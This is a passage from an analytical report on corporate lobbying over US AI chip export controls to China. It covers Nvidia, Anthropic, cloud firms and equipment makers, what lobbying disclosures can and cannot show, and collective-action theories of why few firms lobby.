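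A letter shows who is organised and what they want, but not what share of an industry or profession agrees, because nobody records how many others refused to sign or were never asked. An association's letter is especially hard to interpret. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, but some members may care little about the bill or may have left the matter to others.

News coverage has a similar problem because reporters often quote the same experts. McGuire commented on the remote-access rule in the *Washington Post* in November and on the defence bill for Reuters in December. Both comments are informative, but they are the opinion of one former official.

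## Which companies lobby on chip exports, and what the records show

Nvidia leads the corporate campaign to sell more AI chips to China. It spent about $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than seven times as much as in 2024. AMD and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for American chip companies, have lobbied on the same side. On the other side, Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act. The AI developer Anthropic wants tighter controls and spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the first half of 2026.

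The spending figures come from lobbying disclosures, the quarterly reports that companies and lobbying firms file with Congress. A disclosure is good evidence that a company lobbied on a particular bill, but poor evidence of how much it spent on that bill, and it doesn't show which side the company took.

### What a disclosure contains

Companies that employ their own lobbyists must estimate their total lobbying expenses each quarter, to the nearest $10,000. For each broad subject, such as trade or defence, they list the bills and rules they lobbied on, the parts of government they contacted and the employees who lobbied. They don't have to divide the spending by subject, name the officials they spoke to or state what they asked for.

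Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying across five subjects in the first quarter of 2026. Under trade, it listed the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access Security acts, the annual defence bill and BIS's export rules. It named no bills under the other four subjects, which were energy, labour and competition, computing, and defence. The disclosure doesn't divide the spending by subject. An even split would put about $260,000 under trade, but the real amount could be close to the full $1.29 million. Nvidia listed the same five lobbyists under every subject, so their names don't help in estimating the split.

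Some websites publish spending by issue anyway. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* ranks the issues a company lobbies on by dividing the amount in each filing evenly among the issues it lists. The rankings therefore depend on the assumption that a company spends the same amount on each issue in a filing, which is probably wrong for most companies.

Anthropic (2026) also listed the AI OVERWATCH Act in the first quarter. It described its lobbying as covering "matters related to export controls and model distillation" (distillation means training one model on the outputs of another). Nvidia used similarly neutral language, so the two filings alone don't show that the companies disagree about chip exports.

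Some of Anthropic's lobbying on export controls in the second quarter of 2026 probably concerned its own models rather than chips. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which made its models unavailable and led to urgent negotiations, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter has 25 entries under computing alone, including the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts and bills on children's online safety, military AI and jobs.

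Lobbying disclosures are especially weak evidence of what chief executives do. An employee legally counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could call the president every week without reaching the one-fifth threshold, and he is not among the five lobbyists Nvidia listed. The company's reported total may include part of the cost of his time. Nvidia also reported contacting the National Security Council and two other White House policy offices, but it did not have to give dates or names.

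Companies' lobbying totals are not always comparable, because companies can use different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition, which includes lobbying state governments and appealing to the public about legislation, but covers fewer federal officials. Anthropic uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition, which includes only contacts with federal officials and the work supporting those contacts. It is unclear whether Nvidia's total would be higher or lower under Anthropic's method.

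LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's reported total should already include what it paid outside lobbying firms. Those firms also file their own reports, so adding the two together would count the same money twice. Double counting may explain the unusually high figures in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, which puts combined spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals add up to $4.4 million.

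### The companies and their positions

The bills listed in the table for Nvidia and Anthropic come from disclosures. The entries for the other organisations are based on press reports and public statements, or on which bills would affect their products. Most of the second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). They cover lobbying on every subject.

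| Organisation | Position | Main measures concerned | Latest spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Wants to sell more chips to China | Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access acts, defence bill | $1.25 million (Q2 2026) |
| AMD | Wants softer limits in the defence bill | AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts | – |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Wants looser controls | Commerce Department export rules | $1.8 million (2025) |
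| American equipment makers and their association, SEMI | Mixed interests | MATCH Act | – |
| Oracle | Opposed the AI diffusion rule | AI diffusion rule | About $2 million (Q2 2026) |
| Microsoft | Backed the GAIN AI Act, but wanted a looser diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act, AI diffusion rule | $2.69 million (Q2 2026) |
| Amazon | Its cloud division backed the GAIN AI Act | GAIN AI Act | $4.36 million (Q2 2026) |
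| OpenAI | No clear position on chip sales to China | – | $1.2 million (Q2 2026) |
| Anthropic | Wants tighter controls | AI OVERWATCH, MATCH, Chip Security and GAIN AI acts, AI diffusion rule | $1.97 million (Q2 2026) |

The table leaves out the amounts for AMD and the equipment makers. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that AMD raised its lobbying budget in 2025, while Intel and Qualcomm, two other large American chip companies, cut theirs substantially.

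Nvidia's filings support the published total for its 2025 lobbying spending. Legis1 counts $3.46 million in the first three quarters, and Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, reports $1.46 million in the fourth, for a total of $4.92 million. *Jensen Huang*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, gives $4.97 million. Anthropic's second-quarter figure also fits its filings, since it is 26 percent above the $1.56 million the company reported for the first quarter.

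OpenAI's position on chip export controls is harder to determine than the other companies'. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy in the second quarter. It belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which opposed Tom Cotton's chip security bill, but OpenAI may not share the council's view.

In April 2025, Anthropic publicly supported the AI diffusion rule and called for more funding to enforce export controls. Anthropic presents its position as a matter of national security, but it also competes with Chinese AI developers, who would have fewer chips under tighter controls.

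### Why cloud companies backed a limit on Nvidia

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, argued that it would address chip shortages in the US, according to Bloomberg Government. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the act, and that people at Amazon's cloud division had told Senate staff that they did too. Both companies buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they would have benefited from guaranteed priority.

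Cloud companies' support for the act doesn't show that they wanted to keep chips out of China, because a company could back the act and not object to Nvidia selling the leftover chips there.

Cloud companies have also opposed export controls that affected their own plans. In January 2025 an Oracle executive called the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, one of the most destructive rules ever to affect the American technology industry. The following month Microsoft asked the Trump administration to relax the rule, which would have limited its data centres abroad. Microsoft later supported a limit on Nvidia's sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act's licence exemption for approved American cloud providers would also benefit these companies.

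### Equipment makers, the Netherlands and Japan

The largest American makers of chipmaking equipment are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The MATCH Act should matter more to them than the other four bills, because it is the only one that covers their products. It could help them by holding foreign competitors to the same rules. But it would also require licences for servicing machines in China, which could reduce a steady source of income.

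An American toolmaker could therefore lobby for the MATCH Act's limits on competitors and against the limits on servicing. A disclosure would list both efforts as lobbying on the MATCH Act.

Dutch and Japanese companies have more to lose. ASML and its smaller Japanese competitor Nikon are the only makers of the most advanced type of deep ultraviolet lithography machine, and Tokyo Electron is a major supplier of etching tools. All three sell to Chinese chipmakers and would lose some of those sales if their own governments adopted American limits or the US Commerce Department imposed them.

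The Dutch and Japanese governments also have an interest in deciding their own export policy. Both introduced controls on advanced equipment in 2023, after pressure from the Biden administration. If they matched the American rules before the MATCH Act's deadline, they would keep control of licensing decisions, but their companies would lose business and China could retaliate.

Little of this pressure would appear in American lobbying records, because diplomats who raise these objections with the State Department or members of Congress do not file disclosures. A foreign company that lobbies in Washington through its American subsidiary or a hired firm generally does have to disclose it, and the form has a line for the interests of foreign entities.

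### Hired lobbyists and the trade association

Nvidia spent little on lobbying before 2025. Legis1 counts $5.31 million in lobbying spending from 2015 to September 2025, including $3.46 million in the first nine months of 2025.

Nvidia's five in-house lobbyists have connections to both parties. Stewart Barber worked in the White House and the trade representative's office during Trump's first term, and he represented Intel on export controls before joining Nvidia. Zachary Isakowitz worked at the Treasury in the same administration and later became legislative director for Michael McCaul, who now cosponsors AI OVERWATCH. Two others worked for Democrats in Congress.

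Legis1 also names three outside firms that have worked for Nvidia: Tiber Creek Group, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR Government Affairs. Nvidia's payments to individual firms can be small. The Vogel Group reported $40,000 from Nvidia for the third quarter of 2025, and U.S. Senate records show that another firm received $120,000 for the fourth quarter. Anthropic also hires outside firms. One of them, Aquia Group, reported $240,000 over four filings and listed the GAIN AI Act among its subjects, according to Congress.wiki.

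Companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. CBS News described a "nearly $10.5 million" effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China.

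That sum is larger than one year's spending by Nvidia and the association. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), the news site El-Balad's summary of the CBS report, puts the association's 2025 spending at $1.8 million, including $250,000 for outside firms, and Nvidia's at nearly $5 million. These total about $6.8 million, so the remaining $3.7 million must come from other years or other organisations. It may be Nvidia's spending in the first three quarters of 2026, which would bring the total to about $10.5 million if the third quarter was similar to the first two. Alternatively, CBS may have added up several years of the association's spending.

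If the sum comes from lobbying disclosures, as the components do, it includes money spent lobbying on subjects other than China. Nvidia's disclosures also cover energy and competition policy, and the association has lobbied for federal research funding. The $10.5 million is therefore best read as an upper limit on what these organisations spent on reportable lobbying about chip sales to China over the period it covers.

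Turner's article calls for some caution because its headline links Representative Brian Mast to the lobbying, but Turner never explains how in the text. The article also puts Nvidia's lobbying staff at 34, up from 4 in 2022. Nvidia listed only five lobbyists of its own in early 2026, so the 34 presumably include people at outside firms.

A former official at the association accused Teter of co-opting it to oppose stricter controls. The accusation came from an unnamed source during a scandal, but it gives reason to doubt that the association represents the whole chip industry. If one member largely set its position on China, the association's lobbying and Nvidia's are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

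A company can also oppose a measure through an association without using its own name. According to a notice by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act were technically feasible. Industry groups were opposing the bill. Nvidia could have thought tracking was feasible but still undesirable, but the report weakens any claim that the bill required something impossible.

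Some Nvidia shareholders have asked for more information about this kind of lobbying. A resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors, covers the company's payments to trade associations as well as its direct lobbying. According to the resolution, shareholders currently have to search federal and state databases to piece together a company's lobbying.

### Direct access to the administration

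Huang's meetings with Trump have probably mattered more than anything Nvidia's registered lobbyists did, though no disclosure could confirm it. In April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. The White House then paused planned limits on the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). The timing suggests that the dinner helped, but the administration stopped H20 sales later that month. Nvidia didn't get the decision reversed until July.

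In early December 2025, Huang met Trump and then a group of Republican senators (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Congress was leaving the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill at the time, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. Trump approved H200 sales a few days later. According to the Revolving Door Project, Huang also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, so he formally advises the administration that regulates his company.

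Nvidia and AMD used the same approach against the 2026 defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) summarises a *Politico* report that both companies had increased their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. They wanted the administration to get lawmakers to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping a week earlier. Before Xi's visit, Elizabeth Warren had asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

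Teter's testimony to House investigators on 2 December 2026 gives more detail than any lobbying disclosure. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026), by a former adviser to a House committee, summarises the 183-page transcript. Like Huang, Teter described direct talks between Huang and Trump about the government's share of chip revenue, and he said Trump had asked how different percentages would affect sales. Teter also said that Nvidia considered such fees illegal and had paid none of the 15 percent the administration expected from H20 sales.

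Nvidia also helped write the terms of the sales. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official asked Teter to help work out the conditions under which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal to the government, which gave Chinese customers some influence over the conditions that would apply to them.

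The Commerce Department was asking for help from the company with the most to gain from loose conditions. There can still be good reasons to consult an exporter, since it knows its products and customers better than officials do. Some of the company's help may not have counted as lobbying, because the disclosure law exempts written information that an official has specifically requested.

Teter spoke to government officials, including Howard Lutnick, several times a day, sources told CBS News. He oversees both Nvidia's lobbying and its compliance with the law, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia's policy, *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), requires his approval for certain political activities.

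### The campaign against "doomers"

In autumn 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against the GAIN AI Act, portraying it as a product of left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

The label fitted some of the bill's supporters. Groups worried about the dangers of AI favoured limits on chip sales, and Anthropic's hired lobbyists worked on the bill. But it was an odd description of the bill's Republican sponsor, Jim Banks, who promoted the bill on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First" measure. The campaign surprised Republicans who supported the bill because of China, and did little to answer their argument, since an American company could want to get chips before a Chinese one regardless of its views on human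 extinction.

Lobbying disclosures are of little use for studying a campaign like this. Under Nvidia's accounting method, its quarterly total should include money spent urging the public to oppose a bill, but the filings don't list that amount separately. Warren Davidson's later accusation that corporate lobbyists were behind the online attacks on AI OVERWATCH is equally hard to check, because companies don't have to list payments to influencers.

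### Nvidia and Anthropic compared

Anthropic has recently spent more on lobbying than Nvidia, although Nvidia is vastly larger.

| Period | Nvidia | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.92 million | $3.1 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million | $1.97 million |
| Total | $7.46 million | $6.63 million |

The timing helps reconcile Anthropic's lead in lobbying spending with Nvidia's policy success. Nvidia outspent Anthropic by nearly 60 percent in 2025, and Anthropic moved ahead only after Trump approved H200 sales and Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act that December.

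Much of Anthropic's spending was also unrelated to chips. In early 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it lobbied on defence procurement and its acceptable use policy, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Nvidia may have spent more than Anthropic on the chip bills even in the quarters when it spent less overall.

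Lobbying spending cannot explain much of Nvidia's influence. Amazon and Microsoft spent $17.9 million and $9.4 million on lobbying in 2025, together more than five times Nvidia's total, and the GAIN AI Act they supported still failed. Most of their money went to other subjects, but they could afford to lobby for the act. Nvidia could also have afforded to spend more. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Nvidia's lost sales from export controls at an estimated $50 billion, about 10,000 times what the company spent on lobbying that year.

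Nvidia's relationship with the administration is a more plausible explanation. Huang could speak to Trump directly, while administration officials were accusing Anthropic of being "woke". Some officials also had their own reasons to favour chip sales, as David Sacks's arguments show. They may have needed little persuasion from Nvidia, so lobbying shouldn't be credited with every decision in its favour.

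Nvidia also had an easier task, because the administration could open the Chinese market without Congress by changing BIS's review policy. Anthropic and others who wanted a binding limit needed both chambers to pass a bill, and then needed Trump to sign it or Congress to override his veto. Nvidia could defeat such a bill by persuading a few congressional leaders to leave it out of the defence bill, or by persuading the president to oppose it.

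## Why the costs and the lobbying fall on a few firms

Export controls on AI chips cost a few companies a lot of money, while everyone in the United States shares any security benefit. Theories of lobbying predict that in such cases the companies will organise but the public won't. That fits Nvidia's campaign fairly well, but it fits the rest of the industry less well, because some companies gain from limits on Nvidia's sales and others may have reasons to keep quiet.

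### Why small groups organise and large ones don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people or companies with a common interest won't necessarily act together to advance it, even if they are all rational and would all gain. Scholars had previously assumed that they would. A group's common aim is usually a "collective good", meaning that once anyone obtains it, nobody can keep the other members from enjoying it. Each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit, and it also benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. In a large group, almost everyone therefore waits for someone else to act. Olson thought such a group would organise only if someone forced its members to contribute or rewarded them separately for joining.

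A small group can avoid this problem if one member would gain enough to justify paying the whole cost itself. In Olson's notation, this is true when F > C/V, where F is the member's share of the group's gain, C is the total cost and V is the group's total gain. Suppose a campaign to lift a rule would cost $10 million and success would bring the industry $1 billion. Any company that received more than 1 percent of the gain would profit even if it paid for the entire campaign.

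Groups with one very large member are therefore more likely to get what they want, but the large member pays more than its share. The smaller members benefit from what it obtains, so they have little reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. AMD looks like an example. Nvidia had led the lobbying for a year when, in January 2026, BIS relaxed its review policy for both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

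### Tightening and loosening in Wilson's scheme

The political scientist James Q. Wilson added the question of who pays. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he distinguished four kinds of politics according to whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on the public at large. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, summarises the scheme:

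| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

In client politics, a few companies seek a benefit that costs everyone else a little, so they meet little organised resistance. In entrepreneurial politics, a few organised companies would bear the cost of a policy that benefits an unorganised public, so somebody, often a politician, has to take up the public's cause.

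Gustavsson (1980) notes in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so tightening and loosening the same controls can produce different politics. A ban on H200 sales would be entrepreneurial politics, because it would impose costs mainly on Nvidia and AMD while its security benefit would go to the whole country. Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and Brian Mast have acted as the entrepreneurs. Allowing the sales is closer to client politics, because the two companies collect the revenue and the public bears the risk.

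Some of the other measures belong elsewhere in the table, under interest group politics, because companies on both sides have money at stake. The GAIN AI Act would have cost Nvidia sales, but its benefits would have gone largely to American companies waiting for chips, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The MATCH Act would hurt ASML and Tokyo Electron and could help American toolmakers compete with them.

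*The Politics of Regulation* has drawn two objections. The first, a reviewer's question that DeLong repeats, is what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is partly true of chip sales, since experts disagree about how much an H200 in China would help the Chinese military. The second is that politicians can change who gains and who loses. For this reason, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, sorts policies by whether each side is organised. It uses the term "judo politics" for turning an unfavourable kind of politics into a more favourable one.

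A plain ban on chip sales offers most American companies nothing, but the GAIN AI Act puts American buyers first, which gives some very rich companies a reason to support it. The exemption for approved American cloud companies in the AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar effect. It is unclear whether the sponsors included these provisions to win allies or because they considered them good policy.

### Why one firm lobbies when its industry doesn't

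Olson and Wilson mostly wrote about groups, but in *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017), the political scientist In Song Kim asked why individual companies lobby on trade. He compared lobbying reports from publicly traded American manufacturers with tariff data and found that productive exporters were more likely than other firms to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products differed clearly from their competitors'.

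Kim argues that companies with distinctive products have less incentive to wait for others to lobby. If every company in an industry sells the same steel bolt, a company that wins better access to a market wins it for all its competitors too, whereas a company whose product others can't easily copy keeps most of the gain.

Nvidia sells a distinctive product, and many developers have written software specifically for its chips. The benefits of lobbying for export licences are also more private, because BIS grants each licence to a particular exporter for particular products and customers. A licence for Nvidia to sell the H200 to Alibaba doesn't allow AMD to sell its own chips there. Changes to the general rules are more like Olson's collective good. But tariffs and export controls are different policies, so Kim's results suggest an explanation for Nvidia's behaviour but don't test it.

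AMD's behaviour partly fits both theories. It benefited from the January rule after a campaign led by Nvidia, as Olson would expect of a smaller company. But in autumn 2026 AMD itself also approached the White House about the defence bill, as Kim would expect of a company with its own product to protect.

### When lobbying pays

Olson's condition assumes that a company which pays the cost gets the result. Lobbying only changes the odds, so the condition needs a term for probability. A firm that cares only about expected profit should lobby when

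*s × V × Δp > C*

where *s* is the firm's share of the prize, *V* is the whole prize, *Δp* is how much lobbying raises the chance of winning it and *C* is the cost of lobbying.

If access to China would bring Nvidia $50 billion in sales a year, the estimate of its lost sales that DeepLearning.AI published, and half of that were profit, Nvidia would gain $25 billion a year. It spent about $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, so the lobbying would cover its cost if it raised the chance of access by about 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000. A company with a tenth as much to gain would need to raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points to justify the same spending.

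| Assumption | Profit at stake | Increase in the chance of access needed to justify $4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in sales, half of it profit | $25 billion | 0.02 percentage points |
| A tenth of that stake | $2.5 billion | 0.2 points |
| Sales equal to Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers in its 2025 financial year | $12.5 billion | 0.04 points |
| Sales equal to what Nvidia made under its 2025 H20 licences | $30 million | 16 points |

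The 50 percent margin is a reasonable guess for H200 sales. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. The government's 25 percent charge would reduce that to about 50 percent of the price if Nvidia paid all of it.

The size of the prize is much less certain. Chinese companies might buy far fewer chips than Nvidia hopes, because their government has discouraged purchases. If China bought as little as it did under the H20 licences, lobbying would have to make a large difference to pay for itself, as the bottom row of the table shows. The calculation also assumes that each chip sold in China is an extra sale. When chips are scarce, Nvidia might have sold the same chip to an American company for about the same price. If it could have done so with nine in ten of the chips it sold in China, the prize would again be $2.5 billion.

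Other assumptions make lobbying look less worthwhile than it is. The calculation counts only one year of sales, though a rule change could last for several, and it treats Nvidia's entire lobbying budget as spending on the China question. But it leaves out Jensen Huang's time and any damage to the company's reputation, so lobbying could cost more than the disclosures suggest.

A break-even point of 0.02 percentage points shows that Nvidia didn't need to expect much from its lobbying. It doesn't show that the lobbying achieved anything. If every dollar brought such a good return, Nvidia would have spent far more. Olson separates whether to act at all from how much to do, and the second depends on what the next dollar adds. A company may gain a lot from its first few lobbyists but almost nothing from its fiftieth, especially if the chief executive can speak to the president directly.

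The second row of the table also shows that a smaller chip company would need a *Δp* of only 0.2 percentage points to justify lobbying, so a small stake can't explain why it would stay quiet. A better explanation is that it can add very little to what Nvidia is already doing, so its own *Δp* is close to zero.

Most people who tell pollsters that they support limits on chip sales have no financial reason to do anything more about it. Suppose that keeping the H200 out of China were worth $25 billion to the American public, or a little under $100 for each of roughly 260 million adults. For someone who values an hour at $20, spending an hour writing to a senator would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points.

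### How much the companies depend on China

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers has been large in dollars but has become a much smaller share of its total revenue. The figures come from *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual report, and are for financial years ending in late January.

| Financial year | Revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong | Share of all revenue | Revenue from everyone else |
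|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | $48.6 billion |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | $105.4 billion |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | $196.3 billion |

These totals overstate Nvidia's AI chip sales to China because they also include products such as gaming and car chips. They also count sales by where the customer is headquartered, which may not be where the chips end up. Nvidia's AI chip sales within China had almost stopped by late 2025. According to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025), the company described its sales of data-centre chips to China that autumn as essentially nil.

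After the government required a licence for H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. That is more than 900 times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. Sales under licences granted that August brought in only about $60 million. In February 2026 the government licensed small H200 shipments, but when Nvidia filed its report later that month, it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

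Since then Nvidia's forecasts have assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The company told investors this in February and August 2026. Its November forecast of $130 billion in sales for the following quarter used the same assumption, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia could still sell these chips in China, but any such sales would come on top of the forecast, and investors would have less reason to be disappointed if the US or China blocked them.

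Nvidia has grown very quickly without China. Between the second and third quarters of its 2027 financial year, its quarterly revenue rose by $19.6 billion, nearly as much as it earned from Chinese customers in the whole of the 2026 financial year. The controls have not crippled the company, but it still has a strong reason to lobby, because an additional $50 billion a year is worth pursuing however well the rest of the business is doing.

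AMD is much smaller but was more dependent on China. About a quarter of its 2024 sales came from China, according to its annual report, and it took a charge of roughly $800 million in 2025 when the government stopped sales of its MI308, a chip comparable to the H20.

The American equipment makers depend on China even more. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made about two-fifths of their sales there in their 2024 financial years and about a third in 2025, according to their annual reports. Some of those sales were to foreign-owned factories in China. Applied Materials, the largest of the three, sold about $10 billion in China in 2024, less than half of Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers in its 2025 financial year.

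The percentage of a company's sales that comes from China indicates how badly a ban would hurt it, while the amount of money involved determines how much lobbying is worth. Equipment makers should be the fiercest opponents of controls if the percentage matters more, and Nvidia should be if the amount does. Nvidia has led the campaign over chips, which fits the second explanation, although the comparison is imperfect because equipment makers face a separate set of rules.

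### Other reasons why few companies object

Nvidia lobbies because it has a lot at stake, but that doesn't fully explain why so few companies join it. Four other explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

**Some companies gain from the controls.** Cloud companies and AI developers compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply of chips. *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (Global News, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned in August of memory component shortages, so the competition was still continuing then. Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act is good evidence that this competition leads companies to support limits. If scarcity is their main reason, their interest should fade once chips become plentiful. AI developers have a longer-lasting reason, because limits would leave their Chinese competitors with less computing power even if American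 companies had all they wanted.

**Customers may be afraid to offend Nvidia.** A company that needs scarce chips might worry that lobbying against Nvidia would delay its orders. Some customers also depend on Nvidia for money. In its 2026 financial year, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that buy its chips, and guaranteed $3.5 billion in land, power and building costs for young companies. Amazon's cloud division backed the GAIN AI Act privately. It may have kept its support private to avoid offending Nvidia, but companies often lobby privately for ordinary reasons.

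Nvidia's largest customers have less to fear because Nvidia needs them too. The biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the autumn of 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Microsoft supported the act publicly. Anthropic, the most outspoken supporter of controls among AI developers, can also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. This pattern is consistent with fear among smaller customers, but companies that don't care about the issue would be just as quiet. Confidential interviews with companies that buy from Nvidia might show which explanation is right.

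Opposition to the controls may be broader than companies' own lobbying suggests, because a chip company with modest sales in China can leave the lobbying to the Semiconductor Industry Association and avoid attracting attention. But Nvidia's general counsel has been accused of co-opting the association, and if that is true, its lobbying may reflect Nvidia's views more than those of other members. According to Olson's theory, members of a large association also often join for its other services, so paying dues doesn't show that they agree with its lobbying.

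There is no particular reason to doubt that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, believes the security argument he has made for tighter controls. But tighter controls also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, so the company's support can't show how much the security argument influences its position. Nvidia's executives may likewise believe that selling to China is good for the US, but those sales also benefit Nvidia. A position is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the company money, as it would if an American maker of chipmaking tools supported tighter limits on its own sales.

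The first explanation has the most direct evidence, because companies that stood to gain backed a specific bill. The others may matter, but they mostly concern companies that have said nothing, and several explanations could account for that silence equally well.

### Where the theory fails

Supporters of chip controls are much better organised than the theory predicts for a group with diffuse stakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, FDD Action and American Compass have campaigned for limits, though most of their members and donors have no direct financial stake in chip sales. Olson acknowledged that altruistic people might act for a common cause, but thought this was usually of no practical importance. It has been important in the dispute over chips, where these groups helped lobby for bills that passed committees by very large margins.

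In *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, Congleton (2015) argues that whether a group can organise depends on politics, technology and culture, as well as on its size and economic interests. A network of people who already worry about AI, or about China, can take up the issue of chip exports more easily than strangers could start from nothing.

Other supporters, such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, do have concentrated stakes, so the dispute has moved from entrepreneurial politics towards interest group politics. Wilson's scheme can describe that change, but it would not have predicted which side each company would take. That depended on the details of each measure. Microsoft, for example, opposed the AI diffusion rule but supported the GAIN AI Act.

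The size of Nvidia's stake in China also does not explain the timing of its lobbying. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of the company's revenue in its 2024 and 2025 financial years, and the US had restricted its chip exports since October 2022, yet it spent little on lobbying until 2025. One explanation is that Nvidia could respond to the early rules more cheaply by designing new chips, such as the H20. Another is that it saw little chance of changing the Biden administration's policy and a much better chance under Trump.

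Both explanations fit the decision rule, partly because the rule is so flexible. Outsiders can't observe how much a company thought lobbying would change the odds (*Δp*), so they can attribute lobbying by a company with a large stake to that stake, and a lack of lobbying to a low *Δp*. The rule is useful for checking whether a campaign makes financial sense, but it doesn't reliably predict which companies will start one.

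The theory also does little to explain officials who, like David Sacks, had their own reasons to favour chip sales. Wilson himself rejected the idea that regulated companies' interests determine what agencies do. According to DeLong, *The Politics of Regulation* gives ideas an important role, including those an agency's leaders learned at college decades earlier.

An organised minority can beat an unorganised majority, but it doesn't always. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of stronger background checks at gun shows, which Congress repeatedly rejected even though about 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported them. Nvidia lacks one of the gun lobby's main advantages, a large membership that can punish politicians at the polls. The chapter also notes that politicians may act for an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry enough to vote on an issue.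 The scandal of November 2026 may have created that expectation, since the defence bill released the following month included a temporary ban on Blackwell sales. But senators had already put chip limits into their version of the bill in July, so the scandal can't be the only reason for the ban.

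## The arguments for selling more chips to China, tested

Nvidia's arguments for selling more chips to China could be right even though it would profit from the sales. Jensen Huang, David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and others who favour sales make five main arguments: sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, the revenue pays for American research, a ban helps Chinese chipmakers, the chips on offer are behind the best, and China gets American chips anyway.

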